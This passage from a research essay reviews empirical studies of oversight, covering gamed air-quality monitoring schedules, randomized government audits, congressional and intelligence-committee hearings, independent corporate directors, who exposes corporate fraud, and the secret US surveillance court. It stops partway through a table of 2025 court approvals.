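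Local governments could plausibly be responsible. An area that fails the standard faces tighter rules for its factories and may lose approval for highway projects. State and local agencies also run the stations, so they know the latest readings, which most factories do not. Zou found that cities were 10 per cent more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy, on measuring days. That increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, so other people or methods may have contributed too.

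The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later examined the problem with newer data, from 2014 to 2020. It estimated that pollution was about 9 per cent higher when stations on a one-day-in-three schedule were off, and 4 per cent higher when daily stations were off. Its result for the one-day-in-six stations was inconclusive, so it doesn't neatly replicate Zou, who had found a clear gap only at those stations. A separate analysis of individual stations fits his account better. Air was significantly dirtier during off periods at 36 per cent of the stations with intermittent schedules, compared with 4 per cent of the daily ones.

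The newer study is also weaker. Its national analysis did not adjust for weather or season and did not exclude wildfires, and its pollution estimates drew partly on readings from ground stations, so they were not fully independent of those stations. The inspector general acknowledges several of these limits and does not allege deliberate misconduct at any particular station. The EPA replied that its analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the inspector general.

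Daily stations are scheduled to run every day, but the agencies that run them can shut them for maintenance. An agency could do that when it expects bad air, and the EPA would be unlikely to notice. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, the EPA examined about 20 data points in detail. The inspector general estimated that the agency would file about 446,000 over three years for fine particles alone. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) suggest an easier way to look for evasion in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*. A local government's pollution alerts show when it expects bad air, so an investigator can check whether its monitors tend to stop on those days.

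The EPA stopped publishing the monitoring schedule in December 2024, after the inspector general raised concerns, and promised a tool to detect suspicious gaps by January 2026. Secrecy may stop factories from planning around the monitors, but state and local agencies still can, because they operate the stations and so receive the schedule.

More frequent monitoring can still fail if the monitored party can watch the results. In 2017 Texas regulators gave a company five-minute readings from a nearby monitor, and the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access but withdrew it after receiving the same kind of allegation.

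### What happens after a bad finding

Brazil's federal government selects municipalities by lottery and audits their use of federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made later legal action 20 per cent more likely. They attribute most of the reduction to officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election. This explanation depends on a model of how politicians behave, while the 8 per cent estimate relies more directly on the random selection of municipalities.

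That figure depends on municipalities that the lottery picked more than once. According to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, the sample contained 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so only 292 were repeat audits. The measure of corruption also came from the auditors' reports, so if officials learned from their first audit how to hide corruption better, some of the apparent improvement would be concealment. Olken avoided this problem because his engineers worked separately from the auditors.

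The five cases differ in ways that matter to any overseer.

| Case | Who employed or paid the checker | Could the overseen party predict the check? | What a bad finding could bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, reformed audits | Central pool | The audit, yes; the re-check, no | Closure or loss of power, mostly for the worst polluters |
| Indonesian roads | National audit agency | Yes, with certainty | Public embarrassment and repayment, rarely prosecution |
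| California workplaces | State regulator | No, the choice of firms was random | Penalties and orders to fix hazards |
| Brazilian municipalities | Federal government | No, a lottery decided | Legal action or lost votes |
| US air monitoring | State and local agencies, under EPA rules | Yes, from a published calendar | Costly pollution controls |

Comparing the studies cannot show which feature matters most, because they also differ in country, subject and type of misconduct, so the evidence within each study is more useful. In Gujarat, plants cut their pollution where the regulator was likely to punish them. Zou also checked more than 800 US stations that measured hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day schedule but with no legal standard attached, and found no gap in pollution between measured and unmeasured days. Penalties give people a reason to comply, but also to game the measurement.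 Raising them without making the timing or the measurement harder to manipulate could improve the readings without improving conduct much.

### Limits of the experiments

The parties overseen in these studies were mostly small. The California firms averaged 34 employees, and the Indonesian road projects each cost less than many cars. None could invoke state secrecy to keep an auditor out or keep a finding from the public. A large company or a national agency also has lawyers, political allies and far more ways to influence its overseer.

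The conduct in these experiments was also easy to measure, because researchers could sample waste water, dig up a road, count insurance claims or use satellite data. An engineering college understands a factory's waste water as well as the factory does, so the auditors in Gujarat lacked incentives more than expertise. The experiments are therefore evidence mainly about facts that an organisation hides but an outsider would understand at once. They are much weaker evidence about inspecting a weapons design or surveillance system that an inspector could examine for weeks and still misjudge.

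Complexity also makes random assignment harder to use. Duflo and colleagues note that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so assigning one for longer than a year may be better. But a longer assignment gives the auditor and client more opportunity to reach the kind of understanding that random assignment was meant to prevent.

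## Statistical studies of legislatures as overseers

Congressional committees choose which agencies to question, so testing whether the questioning works requires comparing the problems they took up with similar problems they ignored. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* (2017) made the first large-scale comparison of this kind, using 14,431 criticisms of US agencies from 1991 to 2012.

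One case in his article shows why the comparison is needed. In 2000, after failed Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to build a system for spotting defects and to require tyre-pressure warnings in new cars. The agency was slow to do either, and in January 2002 an inspector general criticised it for the delays, cost overruns and inconsistent decisions about recalls. The next month, a House subcommittee attacked the agency over the delays at a hearing.

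The agency finished the first part of the defect system later that year. But a court struck down its tyre-pressure rule for falling short of the law, and the agency still had no replacement in September 2004. Legislators did not press the agency on its recall decisions, which it was already improving, or on its cost overruns, which continued. The agency therefore fixed one of the two problems the hearing covered and one of the two it left out, so anyone who looked only at the defect system would give the hearing too much credit.

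### Counting problems and hearings

Feinstein collected the problems from twice-yearly reports by inspectors general, editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and yearly lists of management challenges from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. About four-fifths came from the inspectors general. He and an assistant used both software and hand-coding to sort the problems by agency and by 42 subjects, such as procurement, leniency towards a regulated industry and misconduct by an appointee.

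They sorted 5,202 oversight hearings in the same way. Feinstein counted a problem as having had a hearing if there was one about the same subject and agency within a year. He counted it as recurring if that agency and subject appeared in his sources again during the following year.

He then paired each problem that received a hearing with one that did not, matching them exactly on subject and two-year Congress. He also looked for the closest match on nine other factors, including how often his sources had mentioned the problem, whether the agency was mainly a regulator, and how far apart the agency, the committee and Congress were politically.

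Problems that received a hearing recurred 33.3 per cent of the time, compared with 40.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 7.6 percentage points, or 18.5 per cent in relative terms. Feinstein estimates that hearings prevent 47 recurrences a year, but his own rates imply about 18, which is 7.6 per cent of the roughly 236 problems that received hearings each year.

The result is also weaker for the 2,070 problems most likely to divide the parties, such as new regulations and the conduct of appointees. The estimated reduction for these was 14.6 per cent, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Hearings may therefore work best on ordinary management problems, where the agency has less reason to resist.

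### Why committees decline to hold hearings

A congressional committee can call a hearing, but it usually needs the rest of Congress to change the law or cut a budget. Feinstein argues that this threat of legislation gives hearings much of their force. It also gives some committees a reason to avoid holding them. For example, a committee friendly to the mining industry might learn that the mining regulator is wasting money. A hearing might stop the waste, but the committee may prefer to tolerate it rather than risk attracting the attention of a Congress that wants much stricter mining rules.

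To test this idea, Feinstein estimated legislators' political views from their votes and agencies' views from their employees' campaign donations. Hearings were more likely when the committee's views were close to those of the whole chamber. A hearing was 10.6 per cent more likely at the 75th percentile of closeness than at the 25th. Hearings were also more likely when the agency's views were far from those of Congress.

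Feinstein also made the less obvious prediction that committees would hold more hearings on agencies that shared their views, because those agencies would give way more easily. Only one of his four statistical models clearly supported this. A companion study, *Designing Executive Agencies for Congressional Influence* (Feinstein, 2019), found that committees pay more attention to agencies whose leaders need Senate confirmation.

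If he is right about these incentives, an agency that faces no hearings may still have behaved badly. Its committee may know about a problem but not hold hearings because it fears what the rest of Congress would do about it.

### Easy problems and unknown problems

Committees might appear effective because they choose problems that agencies were about to fix anyway. Feinstein's matching partly addresses this by comparing procurement problems with other procurement problems. But some are much harder to fix than others, and he could not measure that difficulty directly. He also acknowledges that he could not measure how much a problem mattered to donors or particular legislators.

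Selection alone could produce Feinstein's result. Suppose easy problems recur 20 per cent of the time and hard ones 55 per cent, whatever Congress does. Hearings would then appear to work as well as he found if 62 per cent of the problems that committees chose were easy, compared with 40 per cent of the ones they ignored. That difference is large for problems on the same subject, but not absurd. Committees may instead choose the worst problems, in which case he has underestimated the effect.

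Feinstein's measure of recurrence is also rough. He counts a new procurement failure at the same agency as a recurrence of the old one. A problem can disappear from the data because inspectors and editors have lost interest, and he has to assume that they do so equally quickly with or without a hearing.

For overseers of secret work, the most important limit of Feinstein's data is that an inspector general, an auditor or a newspaper had written about every problem in it before the committee acted. Feinstein therefore measures whether Congress can get known problems corrected, but his data cannot show how often it discovers hidden ones. Of the 5,202 hearings, 4,801 concerned an agency and subject that his sources had mentioned in the previous year. Some committees may have found the problem independently, but the figure suggests that hearings seldom uncover new problems.

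Hearings are also only the most visible part of oversight. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin and Moore, 2023) describes a House investigation of a secret Facebook group in which Border Patrol agents had joked about migrants' deaths. The committee published its findings after two years without holding a hearing on the group. The GAO also sent 6,248 documents to the two main oversight committees over 11 Congresses. Some of Feinstein's "ignored" problems probably received attention outside hearings. If that attention worked, he has underestimated what oversight as a whole achieves, though Selin and Moore find little evidence in earlier research that congressional review makes agencies more responsive.

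### Committees that oversee intelligence

The problems Feinstein studied came mostly from agencies that outsiders can study. The political scientist Amy Zegart examined the committees that oversee the most secretive agencies. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011), she counted hearings by 15 committees in five separate years between 1985 and 2005, compared members' experience and staff, and drew on more than 80 interviews with officials, legislators and their aides. The intelligence committees held the fewest hearings in four of the five years, even though her 2005 figure for the House committee includes classified sessions.

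| | Intelligence committee | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings in 2005 | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77; Oversight 91; Foreign Affairs 104 |
| Bills considered per year, Senate, 1985–2005 | 6 | Foreign Relations 118; Banking 161; Commerce 241 |
| Members serving ten years or more, Senate | 15% | Armed Services 30%; Banking 31% |
| Members serving ten years or more, House | 5% | Armed Services 32%; Banking 23% |
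| Change in staff, Senate, 1977–2007 | −15% | Armed Services +59%; Banking roughly unchanged |

Few legislators arrive knowing much about intelligence. Only 2 of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 and 2010 had ever worked for an intelligence agency, whereas at least a third of armed services committee members typically have military experience. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said that learning the basics took half of a member's eight-year term on the committee. Members then had to leave because of term limits, which the House has had since 1977 and the Senate had for nearly thirty years, until 2005.

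Supporters of these limits argue that they stop members from growing too close to the agencies. Zegart doubts this, because Congress does not limit service on the armed services committees, where the same danger exists. She thinks legislators like the limits because the limits let them move on to committees that do more for their voters. Secret work wins few votes, and only 4 per cent of the interest groups in a 2008 directory dealt with foreign policy of any kind.

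The committees have little control over money either. They can recommend cutting a programme, but separate appropriations committees decide whether to fund it. The Senate appropriations subcommittee responsible for intelligence also handled the rest of the defence budget, and had seven professional staff to cover about $636 billion. Kit Bond, then vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said it usually got through the whole intelligence bill in "about twenty minutes".

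Agencies could exploit the division of power between the intelligence and appropriations committees. The Senate Intelligence Committee twice voted to end a satellite programme whose cost had reportedly grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, but the appropriators kept funding it. When senators proposed giving the intelligence committees power over appropriations, the Senate rejected the proposal by 73 votes to 24. Only one member of its Appropriations Committee voted in favour, and he also sat on the Intelligence Committee.

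Zegart's evidence about resources is more convincing than her counts of activity. A committee that supervises a few agencies has less to legislate about than one responsible for all of commerce, and a single probing hearing may achieve more than ten routine ones. She acknowledges that such counts miss informal contacts and deterrence. She doesn't measure how the agencies behaved, so she can't show that better-informed committees would have changed it. Her evidence does show why committees would struggle to ask good questions, even of agencies that disclosed everything.

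### Sixty years of Senate hearings

Experienced committees do not always keep asking questions. In *Watchdogs on the Hill* (2015), the political scientist Linda Fowler examined hearings by the Senate's Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees from 1947 to 2008. Her data covered both public and secret sessions, which is an important strength because a committee that had only moved its work into secret sessions would otherwise seem to have stopped.

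Fowler found that both committees held fewer oversight hearings from the 1990s onward, and that they examined the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan much less closely than they had earlier large wars. According to Lawfare's summary, she argues that presidents took power from Congress, but that Congress also withdrew from oversight.

Anderson, reviewing *Watchdogs on the Hill*, expects readers to doubt that the data support such strong conclusions. The number of hearings measures effort, and it might fall because there are fewer problems, better briefings or less diligent senators. Feinstein compiled a list of the problems that committees could have investigated at domestic agencies, but Fowler's series has no equivalent. Comparing wars helps a little, because a long war gives senators plenty to ask about, but wars differ in cost, length and public support.

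More recent research suggests that committees are also hearing from fewer outsiders. In *Where Have All the Experts Gone*, Drezner and Fowler (2025) studied hearings by the national security committees of both chambers from 1995 to 2020. They found that routine duties and a shortage of time left fewer openings for expert witnesses, who can give a committee an independent source of information.

### Oversight and success abroad

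Intelligence officials often argue that scrutiny weakens national security. Colaresi (*A Boom with Review*, 2012) tested this claim by comparing democracies, using data he assembled on press freedom, legislatures' investigative powers, and freedom of information laws that cover national security. All three can help outsiders find out later what a government did in secret.

Colaresi analysed international disputes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each side a strength. A side's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the total for both sides, so a country twice as strong as its opponent would win two disputes in three. He found that democracies with stronger oversight had greater strength. They won more disputes and inflicted more casualties on their enemies. His explanation is that citizens who expect to learn the truth eventually are more willing to support a government that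 keeps secrets now.

Helga Hernes, a former head of Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, identified a gap in this explanation when she reviewed his later book. She wrote that expert oversight bodies rarely examine foreign policy and mostly check surveillance of a country's own citizens. It is hard to see how this work could help a country win disputes abroad. Good government in general may instead explain both the strong oversight and the victories. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018) also pointed out that nobody had yet shown that democracies with strong oversight can act more secretly.

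Even if Colaresi is right, a country can win a dispute while its secret services break the law. His results are therefore better evidence that oversight need not harm security than that it restrains anyone. Strong oversight institutions can also become weaker relative to those of other countries. He reported in Good Authority (2014) that the United States led his ranking of oversight powers in 1975 but had fallen towards the middle by 2005.

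Researchers disagree about whether adding overseers would help. Colaresi suggested a new professional body to audit intelligence for Congress. Tobias Gibson objected in *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014) that when several bodies share a burdensome task, each prefers to leave it to the others. Feinstein, by contrast, wants committees with overlapping responsibilities, because one may act where another has a political reason not to. Neither Colaresi's proposal nor Feinstein's is based on a direct test.

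### Party control, incentives and expertise

The majority party largely controls whether a hearing happens. In Congress, usually only a committee's chair can call one, and members of the minority have no formal right to hold hearings or issue subpoenas. A president whose party controls Congress might therefore expect less scrutiny, which fits Feinstein's finding that agencies politically distant from Congress face more hearings. But the hearings that did take place seemed to work about as well under unified government as under divided government. Estimated reductions in recurrence ranged from 7.3 to 22.9 per cent across the combinations of president and House majority, with no clear difference between the two types of government.

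Party competition seems to have done less to produce oversight of secret agencies. Zegart found that intelligence oversight stayed weak from the 1940s to the 1970s, through 14 years of unified government and 16 of divided. Gregory Smith (2019), however, found that partisan opposition best explained the pattern of US covert operations before Congress reformed oversight in the 1970s. Nedal and Schramm (2025), in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, reply that President Eisenhower used covert action freely against foreign governments while Democrats controlled both chambers.

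Nedal and Schramm argue that presidents authorised fewer covert attempts to change foreign governments when congressional attention to intelligence and covert action was high, and that this attention mattered more than party or formal rules. They measured it by how often legislators spoke about these subjects on the floor of Congress. Such attempts had already fallen sharply before the reforms of 1973–75, and they rose again in the 1980s although many of the new rules were still in force. This timing suggests that rules alone did not constrain presidents, but it does not prove that legislators' speeches did, because disillusionment with the Vietnam War could have made legislators speak more and presidents act more cautiously.

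A legislator who knows little about intelligence can still threaten a covert operation by paying attention to it, because publicity alone may ruin it. Expertise should matter more when an overseer has to judge whether a satellite will work or a surveillance system follows the law. Many legislatures are worse placed than Congress to make such judgements. *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (Saideman, Lagassé and Auerswald, 2023) reports that many lack security clearances, subpoena powers and adequate staff.

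Yet researchers have tested the value of expertise less than its importance warrants. Zegart documents how little expertise the intelligence committees have, but does not measure whether agencies behave differently when their overseers know more. Feinstein measures what agencies do after hearings, but he did not include committee members' knowledge among the 11 factors he matched on. Combining the two approaches would require a record of problems inside secret agencies that did not depend on what the committees had found.

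## Statistical studies of company boards and of how fraud is found

Studies of company boards test more directly how much an overseer's knowledge matters. Outsiders can understand some firms far more easily than others, so researchers can compare what happens when each kind adds outsiders to its board.

An outside director sits on a company's board but does not work for the company. Under US stock exchange rules, a director counts as independent only if he or she has no material relationship with the firm. This excludes recent employees, their immediate families and people whose employer does business with the firm, but not the chief executive's friends.

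Early studies mostly found little sign that independent directors improve a firm's performance. Firms often add independent directors after doing badly, so anyone comparing boards may blame these directors for troubles that began before they arrived. Another possible explanation is that independent directors help some firms and harm others, so the effects cancel out on average.

### Adding outsiders to the board

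Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, addressed both problems by studying firms that had to change their boards. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, required every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent. New stock exchange rules in 2003 also required a majority of the whole board to be independent. Firms that already met the rules could leave their boards alone, while the others had to change them however well they were performing. The researchers found that performance improved when outsiders joined the boards of firms that were easy to learn about, and worsened when the firms were hard to learn about.

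In an earlier draft, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007) describe their measure of how hard it is to get information about a firm. They could not observe what directors knew, so they looked at stock analysts, who also try to understand firms from outside. Their index combines how many analysts forecast a firm's earnings, how far the average forecast missed, and how much the analysts disagreed. Few analysts, large errors and wide disagreement all suggested that information was hard to get.

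In 2000, 36 per cent of the firms did not yet meet the audit committee rule. Over the next five years, these firms raised the outsiders' share of their boards by about 11 percentage points more than the other firms did. The draft gives these estimates for a ten-point rise.

| Cost of information | Yearly profit as a share of assets | Market value relative to assets | Share return over five years |
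|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Up 2.9 points | Up 19% | Up 88 points |
| High | Down 3.9 points | Down 31% | Down 69 points |

For firms in the middle, the effects were small. Across all firms, adding outsiders made no clear difference to performance, much as the older studies had found.

The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. The method assumes that a firm's compliance in 2000 affected its later performance only by changing its board. The two groups started with similar profits and share returns, but firms that had kept insiders on their audit committees may have differed in other ways. Sarbanes–Oxley also changed much more than boards.

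The researchers also estimated that moving from an inside to an outside majority added 387 percentage points to five-year share returns at low-cost firms, which is hard to believe. Firms that had fallen short of the audit committee rule were only 25 percentage points more likely than the others to make this switch. The calculation therefore multiplies any difference in performance between the two groups by about four, including differences unrelated to the board.

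It is also unclear why outside directors did harm at opaque firms. They may have made poor decisions because they knew too little, or chief executives may have shared less information with tougher boards, as in Adams and Ferreira's model.

Firms seem to have taken some account of the problem when they were free to choose their own boards. In 1996 independent directors' share of the board was 6.9 percentage points lower at high-cost firms than at low-cost ones. By 2005 the gap had shrunk to 2.0 points. If the main finding is right, uniform rules pushed outsiders onto the boards where they were least useful.

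### Time, access and secret technology

Duchin and colleagues treat the cost of information as a fixed feature of each firm. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2013), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, note that other researchers think independent directors can make a firm more transparent. If so, the harm might fade as new directors press for better disclosure. Fewer than 2 per cent of the firms in the 2007 draft moved between the low-cost and high-cost groups in either direction from 2000 to 2005, so any such change was probably slow. But the index ranks firms against one another, so it would not show an improvement that they all shared.

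Directors also need time to learn about a firm. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2004) found that large US industrial firms were less profitable when most of their outside directors sat on three or more boards. Chief executives at these firms were also less likely to lose their jobs after poor results, and independent but busy boards were indistinguishable from insider-dominated boards in this respect. Outside directors may also quit when a firm needs them most, another drawback of independence that Stulz describes in *The Dark Side of Outside Directors*, drawing on his research with Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and Angie Low.

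These results imply that appointing more outside directors to a firm whose technology is secret and highly technical will achieve little by itself and may make matters worse. But analysts' forecasts show how well outsiders can predict a firm's earnings, not how well they understand its technology. An analyst could forecast Boeing's earnings accurately while knowing nothing about its flight-control software. The sample would also have excluded private companies such as the blood-testing firm Theranos.

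These studies also measure performance in financial terms, so a board that stopped a lucrative but dangerous project would count as a failure. The findings therefore give reason to doubt uninformed directors' business judgement, but they are only indirect evidence about whether such directors can prevent abuse.

### Who exposes fraud

Research on fraud comes closer to that question. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed small and foreign companies, cases that were dismissed, and settlements below $3 million (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009 manuscript). All the remaining companies settled before a verdict, so no court established that they had intended to deceive anyone.

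The researchers read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who had prompted the fraud's exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press usually calls the whistleblower. Share prices fell by an average of about 20 per cent in the two days around the dates they identified as the start of each exposure, which suggests that most of those dates were right.

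In 64 of 216 cases, the company's own management or board revealed the problem, often after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Business Ethics (2010) gives the full breakdown.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 15% |
| Stock analysts | 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
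| Auditors | 11% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees' share of all 216 cases is lower, at about 12 per cent. The figure for short sellers is partly inferred, because they rarely identify themselves. The researchers credited them when bets against a company had been unusually heavy in the three months before the fraud was exposed. Boards probably deserve more credit than the 64 cases suggest, since a board that stops a fraud early may keep it out of the news.

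Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to protect investors from false accounts, together exposed fewer than one in five of the 152 frauds. Employees and industry regulators often came across the evidence in their ordinary work, whereas SEC investigators had to search for it. Access to inside information raised the chance that a group would expose a fraud by 15 percentage points, but this advantage disappeared when Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements. They conclude that the difficulty of gathering information is a serious barrier in ordinary frauds but not in the largest ones. The media's share rose to 24 per cent under this weighting, presumably because bigger frauds make better stories.

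### What the people who speak up gain and lose

Of the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. A large reward could make up for this. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of the money the government recovers. Three such awards in the sample were worth $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

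Rewards seem to bring more employees forward. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care is also heavily regulated and might have flatter hierarchies, in which more people can see what executives are doing, but neither difference explained the gap. Health care also did not have a higher share of frivolous lawsuits, as it might if rewards mostly encouraged false accusations. The evidence is thin, because employees exposed only 27 frauds in the whole sample. According to Chicago Booth, Lee later studied state laws that offer similar rewards and found signs that they deter fraud. Audit fees fell by about 5 per cent at companies newly exposed to these laws, perhaps because auditors saw less risk.

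Auditors had good reason to keep quiet about fraud. Half of those who exposed it lost the client in the same year or soon afterwards, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors whose client's fraud came out in another way. Dyck and colleagues found no clear evidence that exposing fraud won auditors new clients. The problem resembles the one in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the people who measured their pollution.

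Stronger duties may have helped auditors expose more fraud. Their share of exposures rose from 6 to 24 per cent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals and a tougher auditing standard in 2002. The new legal protection for employees who report fraud had no detectable effect.

Journalists who broke these stories tended to benefit. The researchers compared 17 of them with colleagues in similar jobs. Within a year, 18 per cent of the 17 had a better job and none had a worse one, while 10 per cent of the colleagues had a better job and 12 per cent had a worse one. Ten of the 11 exposures in daily news outlets appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*. Some of these stories may have begun with a secret tip from an employee, in which case the table understates what employees contributed.

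Much of this network depends on a public market in the company's shares. Short sellers and stock analysts made 29 per cent of the exposures, and neither group has a reason to watch a government agency or a company without traded shares. Overseers of such organisations have to rely more on employees, who have the most to lose by speaking up.

### What fraud examiners report

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a newer international survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), also found that employees play a large part in exposing fraud. It covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common means of detection. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, so their tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all the cases. Customers supplied 21 per cent of the tips and vendors 11 per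 cent.

Hotlines and other formal reporting channels may help organisations find fraud sooner and lose less to it. Organisations that had them typically discovered a fraud after 11 months and lost $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 at organisations without them. Organisations with hotlines may also be better run, so the comparison does not show that hotlines caused the difference.

The sample is also far from random. ACFE asked certified examiners to complete an online survey about the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, and the data include only those who chose to reply. The United States and Canada accounted for 43 per cent of the cases. Examiners could describe only completed investigations in which they were reasonably sure who was responsible. The survey therefore provides little information about small frauds and none about undetected ones.

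It also covers only people who defraud their own employer, so its results may not apply to secret organisations. The employer is the victim of such a fraud and usually wants to hear about it, whereas an employee who reports that a company is deceiving its regulator, or that an agency is breaking the law, exposes the employer. Even when the organisation was the victim, owners and executives escaped internal punishment in 12 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent each for managers and other employees.

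### How many frauds stay hidden

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to estimate how many frauds nobody discovers. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron and about a fifth of large public companies in the United States. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion and had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short sellers were also looking for similar frauds.

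The researchers counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Companies had not expected the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred them from starting the misconduct.

Suppose a share F of firms commit fraud, and the chance of detection at an ordinary firm is d. The share of ordinary firms with a known fraud is then d × F. If Andersen's former clients were equally prone to fraud, and the extra scrutiny exposed every case, the share of them with a known fraud is F. Dividing the first share by the second gives d.

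The published results imply that 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients, or 14.4 per cent, corrected their accounts for more than clerical errors. Among the other 2,404 firms, 117 did so, or 4.9 per cent. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection rate of 0.34. For frauds that auditors helped to expose, the implied numbers are 7 of 353 and 14 of 2,404, which give a rate of 0.29. The researchers' best estimate, which combines both measures, is 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), implying that about two frauds in three stay hidden.

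Dyck and colleagues then estimated how common fraud is. In an average year between 1998 and early 2005, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the detection rate for accounting problems, gives about 10 per cent, with a range of 7 to 14 per cent. But the 3.4 per cent covers all kinds of securities fraud, such as failing to tell investors about illegal price fixing. The detection rate for securities fraud alone was 0.47, which would imply a figure of about 7 per cent. They prefer the lower detection rate because a new auditor is unlikely to uncover price fixing, so the extra scrutiny probably missed many such cases.

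Errors in the two assumptions would move the estimated normal detection rate in opposite directions. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80 per cent of the frauds at Andersen's former clients, the rate would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 26 per cent. If Andersen's clients were one and a half times as likely to commit fraud as other firms, it would be 0.33 × 1.5, or about 50 per cent. The researchers call their result a lower bound on hidden fraud, but that is true only if Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other firms.

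The evidence on this point is fairly reassuring. From 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse than other companies on any of eight measures, including two scores that accounting researchers use to flag likely manipulation. From 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the rate at which problems emerged did not differ significantly between the two groups. That also suggests the scrutiny did more than speed up discoveries that would have happened anyway. But nervous new auditors may have insisted on corrections that others would have thought unnecessary, which would make detection in normal times look worse than it was.

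If the estimate holds for the 216 exposed frauds, employees revealed only about 4 per cent of all the frauds companies committed, even though they exposed more than any other outside group. A regulator comparing sources of information therefore needs to know how much each one misses, as well as its share of the discoveries.

The one-in-three figure does not apply directly to intelligence agencies or weapons programmes. Public companies publish audited accounts and attract investors who can profit by exposing fraud, so detection is probably lower where neither is true. Measuring detection in the same way would require a sudden increase in scrutiny of some secret organisations but not others, for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

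## What the records of secret surveillance courts show

Secret organisations rarely publish counts of their own violations. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is a partial exception, because a secret court reviews how the FBI searches intercepted communications, and the government has released many of the court's opinions along with yearly statistics. Outsiders can follow one kind of violation over ten years, from its discovery, through a remedy that failed, to one that appears to have worked. They can also see how much a compliance rate depends on what the FBI logs.

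### A court that hears one side

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978. Its members are federal judges who keep their ordinary posts and take turns hearing secret applications. An official swears to the facts, the Attorney General approves the application, and a judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court hears these applications *ex parte*, meaning only the government takes part.

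In an ordinary trial, the opposing lawyer looks for facts that the other side left out. In a secret surveillance court, the judge has to do this, using a file that the applicant wrote. A careful judge can spot a weak argument in such a file but is unlikely to notice an omission. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) recounts that the office raised concerns in 2019 about whether the FBI's applications to the court were complete and accurate. The office could compare the applications with the FBI's own files.

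Appeals also favour the government. A special review court hears the government's appeals against refusals, but targets who don't know about an approval cannot appeal against it. Phone and internet companies can challenge an order to help with surveillance, though they may care less about it than their customers would.

The court can appoint an *amicus curiae*, an independent adviser on law or technology. In 2018 such advisers proposed that FBI staff write down their reasons for searching for information about an American before seeing the results. The judge approved of the idea, and Congress later enacted a stricter version. Since 2024 at least one adviser has had to take part in each yearly review of the Section 702 programme, under which agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Advisers can dispute the government's reasoning, but they still depend largely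 on the government for the facts.

Judges who hear both sides have sometimes disagreed with the secret court about the law. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that the secret court rejected the argument that the FBI needs a warrant, or a recognised exception, to search this data for Americans. A federal appeals court gave the argument some support in 2019, as did a trial judge in the same case in December 2024. The case suggests that having an opponent in court can affect how judges rule, though one case does not prove the secret court wrong.

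### Two ways to count approvals

In 2025 the court approved every final application for electronic surveillance, but it granted only 61 per cent of proposed applications as written. Both figures come from the Department of Justice's yearly letter to Congress (2026).

| Outcome in 2025 | Final applications that included electronic surveillance | Proposed applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both |
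|---|---|---|
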